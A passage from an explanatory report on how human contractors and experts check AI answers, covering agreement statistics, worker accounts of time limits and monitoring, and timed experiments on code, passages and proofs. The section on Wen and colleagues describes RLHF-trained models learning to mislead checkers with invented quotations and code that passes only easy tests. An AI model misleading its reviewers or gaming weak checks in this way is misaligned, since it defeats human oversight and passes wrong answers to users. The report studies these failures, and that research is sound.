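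Ghanem suggests testing for this, at least where enough real errors are known, by comparing how often a checker misses the writer's own errors with how often she misses errors that someone planted separately. If a contractor missed 20% of planted errors and 40% of a model's own, her gold score would understate her false approval rate by half.

### Agreement and hidden answer keys

Agreement between checkers is cheaper to define, because nobody has to know the right answer. Researchers usually correct it for luck. If two people each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a widely used statistic, subtracts this:

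κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two checkers each approve all 800 right answers in the example and the same 100 of the 200 wrong ones. They agree on all 1,000 answers. Each approves 90% of them, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is (1 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 1, but each checker's false approval rate is 50%.

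Correlated misses can even raise kappa. If the two reviewers in the earlier example had each judged all 1,000 answers, independent misses would have given 76% agreement and a kappa of 0.25. Correlated misses would have given 82.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.45. A project manager relying on kappa would prefer the reviewers with correlated misses, even though they let through twice as many wrong answers.

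A low kappa can mislead too. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted 100 test items into two categories and agreed unanimously on 84% of them, but the version of kappa for more than two people was 0.25. When almost everything belongs in one category, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Reviews of a good model's answers would often be this lopsided, because reviewers would approve most of them.

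Surge AI uses a puzzle to show the danger of rewarding agreement. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Surge AI says that 80% of people answer that it cannot be determined. A platform that scored workers by consensus would penalise the minority who answered correctly.

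Khan chose hidden answer keys over measuring agreement between annotators because, she argues, a mistake shared by all three of her annotators would look like consensus but show up against a key. Measuring agreement would also have meant paying all three to do the same recordings. Harvey and colleagues found that most of the annotation managers they interviewed still tried to reach high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, though several acknowledged that it doesn't establish correctness.

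Where an answer key exists, it is clearly a better measure than agreement. Agreement still helps find unclear instructions and cases that deserve a longer look, and it can be measured even when nobody has settled the answer. A key's quality also depends on how much its authors know. Khan's key came from doctors, administrators and the most senior annotator, who knew more than the people being tested. If general practitioners wrote the key for a chemotherapy question, an oncologist who corrected their mistake would lose marks.

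## What workers and reporters say about time limits and unfamiliar subjects

Vendors' handbooks describe how checking should work, but most of what the public knows about daily practice comes from contractors who have talked to journalists and unions. Many of them earn about $15 an hour rating chatbot answers and search results. A few of these raters have doctorates, but they are not the highly paid specialists Mercor advertises. Other contractors are lawyers, designers and screenwriters on Mercor's projects. People in both groups say they get too little time, and some say they have to judge subjects they don't know.

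### The GlobalLogic rule

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, supplies contractors who rate the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch, which had seen internal guidance, reported that Google had told these contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions of the rule. The old one told contractors to skip a task if they lacked the "critical expertise" to rate it, such as in coding or math. The new one read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and told contractors to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent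 form.

One contractor objected that skipping a task was supposed to make ratings more accurate "by giving it to someone better". Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports a concern that Gemini could become more likely to give users wrong information on sensitive subjects such as healthcare.

Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. A rater who knows no medicine can still report that a table in a medical answer is garbled. Google said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking people to rate only what they understood.

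If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, a false approval doesn't directly change Gemini, but it can still mislead anyone who reads the results. Averaging many ratings doesn't help if the raters all lack the same knowledge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers need a specialist, and 30 of those are wrong. If the raters approve 25 of the 30 and make no other mistakes, Gemini's measured accuracy is too high by 2.5 percentage points overall and by 25 points on the specialist questions. Google could avoid this by setting aside the ratings with notes or sending those answers to a specialist. Its reply, as Engadget reports it, doesn't cover what happens to the notes.

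Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark released that week, which tests whether a model's answers are accurate "with respect to given inputs". Such a test could catch a model that misreports a leaflet about a chemotherapy drug, but it is less useful when a user asks about a dose without supplying a leaflet.

The new rule is defensible. A skipped prompt reaches a specialist only if the project has one, and a worker who could judge a hard prompt may skip it because it is slow. A partial rating with an honest note may be more useful than no rating. But if the form still requires a truthfulness score, a rater who understands only the answer's grammar and layout has to enter one anyway.

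Google does not appear to have announced a return to the old rule. GlobalLogic workers have since campaigned mostly about pay and job security, which they raised in a demand letter in April 2025, according to The Nation (2025). A woman who works with the raters estimated for the magazine that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI contract workers at seven to ten companies. GlobalLogic declined to comment. In September 2025, the company dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about pay discrepancies, AFP reports.

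### A survey of 160 data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) gives some idea of how common such complaints are. For that study, the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median wage was $15 an hour.

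Of these workers, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time", or AET, for each task. More than half of that group, or more than a third of the whole sample, said the AETs were often too short to complete the task accurately. More than 60% said they escalated or skipped tasks at least once in a while because they lacked time, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping probably helps accuracy, since the alternative is to guess.

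Of the report's respondents, 20% said they get tasks for which they lack adequate training several times a day and 26% said several times a week, a total of 46%. Another 37% said at least once a month, and 13% said never. In the report's summary, the share who regularly get such tasks is 87%, which seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". That is a loose use of "regularly", because it counts people who get these tasks as rarely as once a month.

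In interviews, a worker with a PhD said their employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A GlobalLogic worker had spent a year learning to judge a model's answers for accuracy, tone and relevance when the company changed her assignments without warning. She now does completely different tasks each day. A Telus worker said the training covered only routine tasks, though harder ones came up several times a week.

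The vendors' documents suggest that reviewers may know less than the people they review. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone without that expertise had marked down a response. The worker said managers often discouraged appeals and advised people to raise their average by doing more good tasks. If that is typical, a checker who correctly spots an error may have little reason to argue with a reviewer who misses it.

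Of the respondents, 14% found it completely clear which metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing, half found it somewhat unclear, and 36% found it very unclear. Workers who don't know how their employer weighs accuracy against speed will probably focus on speed, because they can see the clock.

### What happens when a task runs over

In interviews, workers described several ways their time limits are enforced. One worker for Digitive, which supplies staff to GlobalLogic, checks facts all day and has five minutes for each task. "I feel like a factory worker for knowledge," she said. A Telus worker who reviews YouTube videos for rule violations may get five minutes for a three-hour video. Anyone who takes ten minutes is paid for five, which would reduce the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported to $7.

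The former Outlier worker described a harsher rule on certain projects, where a task expires at its maximum time and the contractor earns nothing for it, even if they run over by only a minute. The worker also recalled projects with an average target of five minutes that included essay-length texts to read, grade and comment on.

Workers at Appen and Accenture made similar complaints when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg report in which the workers described reviewing the chatbot's answers very quickly for as little as $14 an hour.

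Competition between vendors can make the limits tighter. Another Digitive worker said the person in charge of rating projects for Google told staff at a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The company had not yet secured the project.

Dzieza found a related cause at the companies that recruit professionals. When a developer changes its instructions between batches, each task may take longer than the vendor's quoted price allows for. The vendor can then cut pay or get people to work faster. Nearly every Mercor worker he spoke to said that demands had grown while time and pay had shrunk. One of them, whom he calls Katya, had enjoyed a project writing rubrics. On a later, nearly identical project, she also had to find requests that the model would fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

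The contractor whose target fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half, was a retail expert who wrote requests for inventory dashboards.

### Monitoring and unpaid hours

Mercor contractors install a program called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers and times their work to the second. Contractors who stop typing for a few minutes see a prompt about whether they have been working, and the company may deduct time the program classifies as unproductive. Companies told Dzieza that they need such software to track hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. Their concern is reasonable, since they pay strangers by the hour to work at home.

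A lawyer who spends ten minutes reading a court ruling types nothing, so Insightful may not be able to distinguish her from someone who has left her desk. It is unclear whether the software penalises this kind of reading, but a contractor who fears a penalty may still read less.

Chris, a television producer who also spoke under a pseudonym, saw colleagues post in the project's chat that they had gone over the target time on a tricky task and hoped this would be all right, and the next day they were gone. He began turning off Insightful, the time-tracking software, while he read instructions. He also turned it off when he passed the target time, and kept working for free.

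His unpaid time may well have improved the work, but it would also have hidden how long the work took. If a task needs five hours and its author records three and a half, a manager could reasonably conclude from the vendor's figures that three and a half is enough, and use them to justify the target or lower it again. This is an inference, since Mercor has not published how it sets targets.

A shared pool of tasks can create pressure to work quickly even without a target. On one of Katya's projects, managers announced new tasks in the chat and people would "jump on them like piranhas" until none were left. If she spent longer on one task, others could take the rest in the meantime.

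Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg responded to the complaints by saying that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Her response addresses the complaints about sudden cancellations better than those about target times.

### How a time target changes a check

No worker in these accounts describes doing the same check both slowly and quickly, so the effect of time limits on accuracy has to be inferred. Researchers have tested parts of this inference in timed experiments. The arithmetic of a single check shows why shortening the time target could matter more than the size of the cut suggests.

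Suppose a doctor is checking a 500-word answer about a drug, and it contains ten claims she could look up. Reading the answer takes two minutes, and checking each claim takes three. She spends ten more minutes thinking about what the answer should have mentioned but didn't, such as another medicine the patient takes. Writing her verdict takes five minutes, which brings the total to 47.

If her target is 15 minutes, she has eight minutes left after reading the answer and writing the verdict, enough to look up two claims. The target is about two-thirds shorter, but she looks up four-fifths fewer claims and has almost no time to think about omissions. With five minutes, she can't look up any claims and has to shorten the verdict.

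Which claims she checks matters as much as how many she checks. If exactly one of the ten is false and she picks two at random, she has a 20% chance of finding it. But a sensible doctor looks up whatever seems odd, which makes her more likely to catch a clumsy error and less likely to catch one that sounds like a textbook. She has to judge the other eight claims from memory and from how the answer reads.

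A programmer faces the same problem with code. She may have to install the program, create a database and fill it with realistic orders before she can run a useful test. When time is short, she can run the tests that came with the task and read the rest of the code. But those tests may never place two orders at the same moment, so she could miss a bug that appears only then.

The tax lawyer will find Anna's missing deadline only if she thinks to check for one, and a contractor in a hurry is likely to skip checks that nobody has asked for.

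When time runs out and an annotator has found nothing wrong, approving the answer is easier than rejecting it, since usually only a rejection needs a reason. A rule that cancels her pay if she misses the deadline adds to the pressure to approve, because she risks that pay by spending the last few minutes on a vague suspicion.

More than half of the surveyed workers with AETs said theirs were often too short, but more time would not prevent every false approval, because some checkers lack the knowledge to find the error. Short time limits probably do the most damage when a checker knows enough to find the error but has to look something up first.

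### When contractors earn money only if the model fails

Some projects pay contractors to find questions that a model gets wrong. On one Outlier project, the worker in the union survey had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it didn't. Reboot's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a similar arrangement for mathematicians, who write questions with answers. If the model quickly gets a question right, the platform considers it too easy and doesn't pay.

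Paying mathematicians only for questions that a model fails could produce wrong reference answers. If a mathematician makes a mistake in her own solution, a model that solves the problem correctly will appear to have failed, and she may be paid for the question without noticing her mistake. Suppose mathematicians write 1,000 questions and get the answers to 50 of them wrong, while the model solves 90% of all the questions. Among the 950 questions with right answers, the model fails on 95. On the other 50, it appears to fail nearly every time, because its answer rarely matches the wrong one. The mathematicians are therefore paid for about 145 questions, and about a third of those have wrong reference answers, compared with 5% of all the questions they wrote.

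With a better model, a larger share of the paid questions would have wrong answers. If the model solved 98% of the questions, only 19 of its failures would be real, and that share would be nearly three-quarters. Real projects will differ from this invented one, but workers do report that failures have become harder to find. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week for questions the model got wrong. By late 2025 he was lucky to manage one a week, because the model found the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about.

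Other mathematicians must then approve each question and its answer, and they are responsible for catching wrong answers. To do that, they would have to solve each problem themselves. Reboot reports that the platform advertises $50 an hour but pays $25 for reviewing, which makes up half the tasks. If both kinds of task took equally long, the average would be $37.50 an hour, and the unpaid questions would lower it further.

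### Contractors who use chatbots

Dzieza reports that all the data companies forbid contractors to use AI for their work. The companies are selling human expertise, and models trained on the output of other models can gradually get worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. Employees at these companies told him that they constantly struggle to screen out AI-written work.

The retail expert broke the rule after her target dropped to three and a half hours. She turned off the Insightful monitoring software, gave her prompt to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked, "How can I work this so you guys can't answer it?" Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and told it to make the text sound more human if it did.

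She used the chatbots to write a request, not to check an answer. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media about people who rate answers for OpenAI, under a headline that says they "cheated with AI". It is unknown how many contractors use chatbots to check answers, and those who do have good reason not to admit it.

A checker who pastes an answer into a chatbot and copies its verdict could do harm that is hard to see. If the checker is a doctor, her credentials would be real and her verdict would arrive within the time limit, but the developer would be paying for her opinion and receiving another model's. If that model had learned from similar data, it might well accept the same wrong dose as the first, for the same reasons that similar AI auditors miss the same faults. A chatbot can also point out a claim that she had not thought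 to check, so a vendor that perfectly enforced its ban on chatbots would lose some corrections.

### Who speaks, and what they may say

The people in these accounts chose to come forward. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks. The introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* describes the survey as voluntary and lists helping worker organisations to build "worker power" among its aims. Workers with a grievance were probably more likely to spend ten minutes on it. The percentages therefore describe 160 respondents and can't be applied to the whole workforce, especially not to lawyers paid several hundred dollars an hour.

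Dzieza's interviews cover the better-paid work in more detail, and his subjects include a playwright who earned $10,000 a month and people who lost their projects. But most of the people he interviewed write prompts, rubrics or model answers, and few describe judging an answer they could not verify. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

Fear may also keep people with worse experiences from speaking. The dismissals at GlobalLogic came after workers had complained. SOMO, a research group that studies multinational companies, cites a report by Intercept Brasil that one platform used by Google made workers give up their right to take legal action together. Mercor's contractors filed three class actions in the six months before March 2026, but those cases are about whether they are really employees.

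Because of confidentiality agreements, outsiders hear a good deal about annotators' working conditions but almost nothing about the answers they check. One Mercor agreement lets people say little more than that they provide expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Workers are so careful that they invent new code names for projects that already have one. A doctor, for example, can say that she had too little time, but she can't publish the drug answer she approved and later found to be wrong.

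None of these accounts measures how many wrong answers workers approved, or compares people on short time targets with people on long ones. Vendors could find this out more easily. A Telus rater said the company tests its raters every week with quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy, so it presumably measured accuracy.

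## Timed experiments on checking code and written answers

Contractors rarely find out how many wrong answers they approved. Researchers can count these mistakes by giving people answers already known to be right or wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot. RLHF trains a model to write answers that people approve of.

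Their paper is widely cited, but in 2026 three other researchers found serious faults in how its models had been trained. These faults undermine the paper's main conclusion but not its measurements of how well people check answers.

### The experiment

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs written by a model. The programs were solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A test is an input with its expected output, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their own. They couldn't copy the code, which made it harder to ask ChatGPT whether it was correct.

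Another 35 people, hired on the freelance site Upwork, judged answers about long passages. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and each person had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passage was on the screen, but most adults would need about 15 minutes to read its roughly 3,700 words. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

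These participants had passed a screening. Wen and colleagues had hired 20 programmers and 45 readers, given each person ten practice items, and dropped those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or appeared to be using ChatGPT.

For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected verdicts on the model's answers from before and after the training. Both versions of the model were right on 100 questions, both were wrong on 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the results to match the model's normal mix of answers, and calculated false approval rates only from questions that both versions got wrong. Checkers did not know which version they were judging and never saw the same question twice.

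Checkers gave their confidence that an answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, and $2 for "unsure". They earned $2 for a wrong verdict at 75% confidence and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence.

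A programmer who had no idea whether the code was correct would therefore earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence, but only $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues set the rates this way to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. Some of the approvals they counted were probably guesses.

### How many wrong answers got through

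| Task | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, each with a different reward. The task-specific reward was designed to match the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about such passages without a time limit. The general reward was designed to match the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' answers.

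False approvals rose by 18.3 percentage points on programs, and by 24.1 and 23.5 points on passages. The model's answers were hardly more accurate than before. After the task-specific training, readers gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The checkers put at least as much effort into the trained model's work. Programmers spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests, and readers used their full three minutes for both versions. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors when checking the trained model's programs. But the sample was small. By design, only about 100 of the questions had wrong answers from both versions, so chance alone could move each false approval rate for programs by nine or ten percentage points.

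### Two simple tests

In a pilot study, programmers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, and the tests were simple, with no large numbers or complicated text. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so they based the reward on this testing habit instead. During training, a program earned full reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

Whether a program passed two easy tests predicted a checker's verdict better than whether it worked. Passing the tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one checker and another. The correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

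One of the APPS problems shows how a wrong program can pass. People are queuing for a film, and a ticket costs 25 rubles. Each person has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the clerk starts with no money. Can the clerk give everyone change, in the order they are standing? Here is an invented solution that is wrong:

```python
def can_give_change(notes):
    cash = 0
    for note in notes:
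        change = note - 25
        if change > cash:
            return "NO"
        cash = cash + 25
    return "YES"
```

A hurried checker might try a queue with notes of 25, 25 and 50, for which the program correctly returns YES. For 25 and 100, it correctly returns NO, because the clerk has 25 rubles and owes 75 in change.

For the queue 25, 50, 50, the program again returns YES, but the correct answer is NO. The clerk gives the only 25-ruble note to the second customer, has only a 50 left, and cannot give the third customer 25 rubles in change. The program tracks how much money the clerk has but not which notes. It would earn full reward under the training scheme if the two easiest tests resembled the first two queues.

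The real cases were similar. One of the trained model's programs passed all four tests that a checker wrote, and the checker was certain the program was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

### What the wrong answers looked like

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a checker tried. Checkers usually wrote three to five tests, and after training, some wrong programs passed them all. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled conditions, so checkers relied more on their tests. Checkers often began by looking for code that would crash in unusual cases, for example by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes.

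When answering questions about passages, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. Asked about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read, the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds. It supported this with invented quotations that gave precise estimates of the benefit to the British and Australian economies. The reader agreed, citing the estimates, but even if they had been real, they were about national economies and not publishers' income.

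The trained model also selected real lines that seemed to support the wrong answer, which can mislead even a reader who looks them up in the passage. After training, the model more often defended a single wrong answer throughout. In one case, the untrained version had argued for one answer and then drifted into supporting the other, which revealed the mistake.

### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally meant to build on this experiment. When they re-ran the training on passages, the model chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They looked for the cause and published what they found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

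During training, the model had received only the beginning of each passage, less than a tenth of an average one. Chandna and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86 to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to write plausible arguments.

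The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens (the fragments of words and symbols that models process). Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check.

They repeated one of the three training runs, the one on passages with the general reward, but let both the model and the reward model see the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human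 part of the study.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, since human judges often can't read everything either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model was given, but it is less convincing for the model that writes the answers, because a developer would normally give a model the document it is being asked about. The original paper does not mention either restriction.

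Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence of the effect. In that study, RLHF raised the share of a model's responses that got a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

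### What survives

The increases in the table can't be attributed to normal training. For passages, the model was rewarded for persuasive arguments about texts it had mostly not seen. The programming result is more credible, because the faults there were milder and nobody has re-run the experiment without them. But the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, so the result shows what can happen when a developer trains a model against a check as weak as the one these students made.

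The measurements of the checkers are more reliable, because the faults affected how the models learned, while the checkers could see the whole passage or problem and the reference answers were sound. Even before the disputed training, programmers approved about 30% of wrong programs, and readers approved 41 to 47% of wrong answers about passages. The higher rates after training are also valid measurements of how people judged answers that had become more convincing without becoming more accurate, whatever the cause.

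The same readers, given the same three minutes, approved between 41% and 70% of wrong answers, depending on which version of the model wrote them. A false approval rate therefore depends on both the checker and the errors being checked. If a vendor measured its contractors on one model's mistakes, the rate might not apply to the next model. The models in this experiment were small and are now years out of date, so their mistakes may not represent the ones contractors see today.

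### Professional programmers

Professional experience doesn't necessarily help. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Participants each saw ten short functions, were told to assume the functions were correct, and judged whether an AI-written assertion described each one accurately.

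Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, roughly 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. Neither general programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

Suppose these programmers had checked 1,000 assertions, 200 of them wrong. They would have approved 591 of the correct ones and 102 of the wrong ones, so the share of wrong assertions would have fallen only from 20% of the original set to 15% of those approved. They would also have rejected 209 correct assertions to catch 98 wrong ones.

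One incorrect assertion was for a function that returns the items two lists share, each once. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of those who saw it noticed the error. As with the cinema queue, the obvious cases don't reveal the mistake. The assertion holds for both examples in the function's documentation, because neither has a repeated item in the first list.

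Participants took an average of 97 seconds to approve a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. The difference fits the idea that finding an error takes extra work, although participants may also have spent longer because they had already noticed something odd. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. Those who judged an assertion wrong usually worked through an example that would break it. The programmers relied on intuition in only 12 of the 50 judgments, but these included 7 of the 11 mistakes.

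Experts who know a particular program well seem to be stricter. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers decide which patches, or proposed code changes, a project accepts. Most of the patches had passed automated tests. METR told the maintainers this, but not who or what had written the code, and they could not run tests themselves.

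The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests would not be accepted. Some did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written.

This shows that experts who know the code can object to work that passes tests, but it does not show how many wrong patches they miss. METR had no separate answer key, and a maintainer who rejects working code because it is clumsy has not caught a wrong answer. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human programmer normally would. Running more tests would not necessarily have shown which patches were wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025),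 researchers confirmed by hand that 22 patches were wrong even though they had passed the benchmark's tests. Half of these would still have passed every test the developers had written.

### Checking AI-written code at work

Believing that AI wrote code may make people look at it longer without checking it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but some parts were labeled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labeled code longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but their eye movements suggested they read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time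 helped.

Many programmers check code in their everyday work much as Wen's students did. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 73% said they ran AI-written code and looked at the output, but only 27% said they used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. A quarter said they read every line thoroughly before running the code. All but one had accepted AI-written code and later discovered a subtle bug.

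Reviewers also review less thoroughly when they have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of changes that got a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment doubled. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, though He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects.

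People often don't review AI-written code on public projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found that 61% got no review, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%. Vendors pay contractors to look at every answer they are assigned, but a contractor with a full queue must choose, like the company's engineers, between reviewing each item properly and keeping up.

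### How well students and freelancers stand in for contractors

Low pay is unlikely to explain the errors in Wen's experiment, because the pay was similar to what many contractors earn. A student who used all ten minutes and was right and fully confident every time would have made $54 an hour, and a reader who was always right would have made $60. Mercor offers its PhD-level reviewers $50 to $70 an hour.

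Students may be less careful than professionals when nothing depends on accuracy. For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked master's students and 14 professionals to choose between security patches. They discarded 26 responses from participants who failed most of the attention checks, which asked for simple facts such as the name of a new function. None of the 14 professionals failed. Both patches in each pair were sound, so the study can't show which group would have approved more wrong ones. Wen and colleagues removed careless students and paid the rest for correct verdicts, so inattention probably matters less in their study.

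The students are a reasonable substitute for contractors who check short, self-contained programs. The work is much the same, and Kaufman and colleagues found no advantage from experience on a similar task. Contractors who judge changes to large programs may do better than the students if they know the program, as maintainers do, or worse if they can't run it.

The comparison is weaker for doctors and lawyers. The readers had the passage that contained the answer but lacked the time to read it. A doctor judging a chemotherapy dose may have no such document. But her professional knowledge lets her reject some wrong answers at once, while the readers had no special knowledge of the passages. Her false approval rate could therefore be higher or lower than theirs.

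The experiments may also overstate how well checkers do in ordinary work. About half of the answers on most of Wen's questions were wrong, as were half of the assertions Kaufman and colleagues used. A contractor checking a good model sees far fewer errors, and rare errors are easier to miss.

Neither experiment compared the same task with and without a time limit, so they can't show how many more errors people would catch with more time. The programmers who judged assertions approved half of the wrong ones, even though they typically spent only about two minutes on each and could apparently have taken longer, so a longer limit helps only if checkers have some reason to use the extra time.

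## Studies of people grading mathematical proofs

A complete written proof contains everything a mathematician who knows the subject needs to check it, although an ordinary proof can't be run like code. Checking it takes time and attention, but no outside evidence such as patient records or access to a company's servers. Studies of proof grading therefore come close to showing how well experts check answers when they have all the evidence.

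### Final answers, steps and whole proofs

A contractor can compare the final answer with a reference answer, label each step, or grade the whole proof against a marking scheme, which lists the points that each part can earn. These methods can give different verdicts on the same work. Here is an invented solution to a simple problem, finding the largest area of a rectangle whose perimeter is 20 metres:

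1. The length and width add up to 10 metres.
2. They play the same role in the problem, so the area is clearly largest when they are equal.
3. Both are then 5 metres, and the largest area is 25 square metres.

The answer is right, so a contractor who compares final answers approves it, but the reasoning in line 2 is invalid. Suppose the problem had asked for two non-negative numbers that add up to 10 and have the largest sum of squares. The two numbers play the same role there too, but 5 and 5 give 50, while 10 and 0 give 100. The word "clearly" takes the place of a short proof: if the sides are 5 + *t* and 5 − *t*, the area is 25 − *t*², which is largest when *t* is zero.

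A contractor who labels steps has to decide how to label line 2, because its conclusion is true but the argument doesn't prove it. A contractor with a marking scheme might give two points out of seven, for lines 1 and 3.

Some 2025 models often reached correct answers through invalid reasoning. In one part of *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), experts graded the proofs in solutions that had the correct final answer. Requiring a valid proof lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 8%, but that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. The two models had similar numbers of correct final answers, so a contractor comparing only final answers would have seen little difference between them.

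### Labels for each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes an early step-labeling project at OpenAI. The labelers, who apparently worked through Scale AI, judged solutions a version of GPT-4 had written for competition problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and brought the solution closer, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In practice, they could also choose neutral for a step that was technically valid but subtly misleading. This let the researchers put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. They later tried counting neutral steps as good and as bad, and counting them as good worked better.

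The instructions also required even a neutral step to contain only computations that were easy to verify, so a labeler could mark a long, unexplained calculation negative without working out whether it was right. The vendors' handbooks give contractors no such rule for answers they can't verify.

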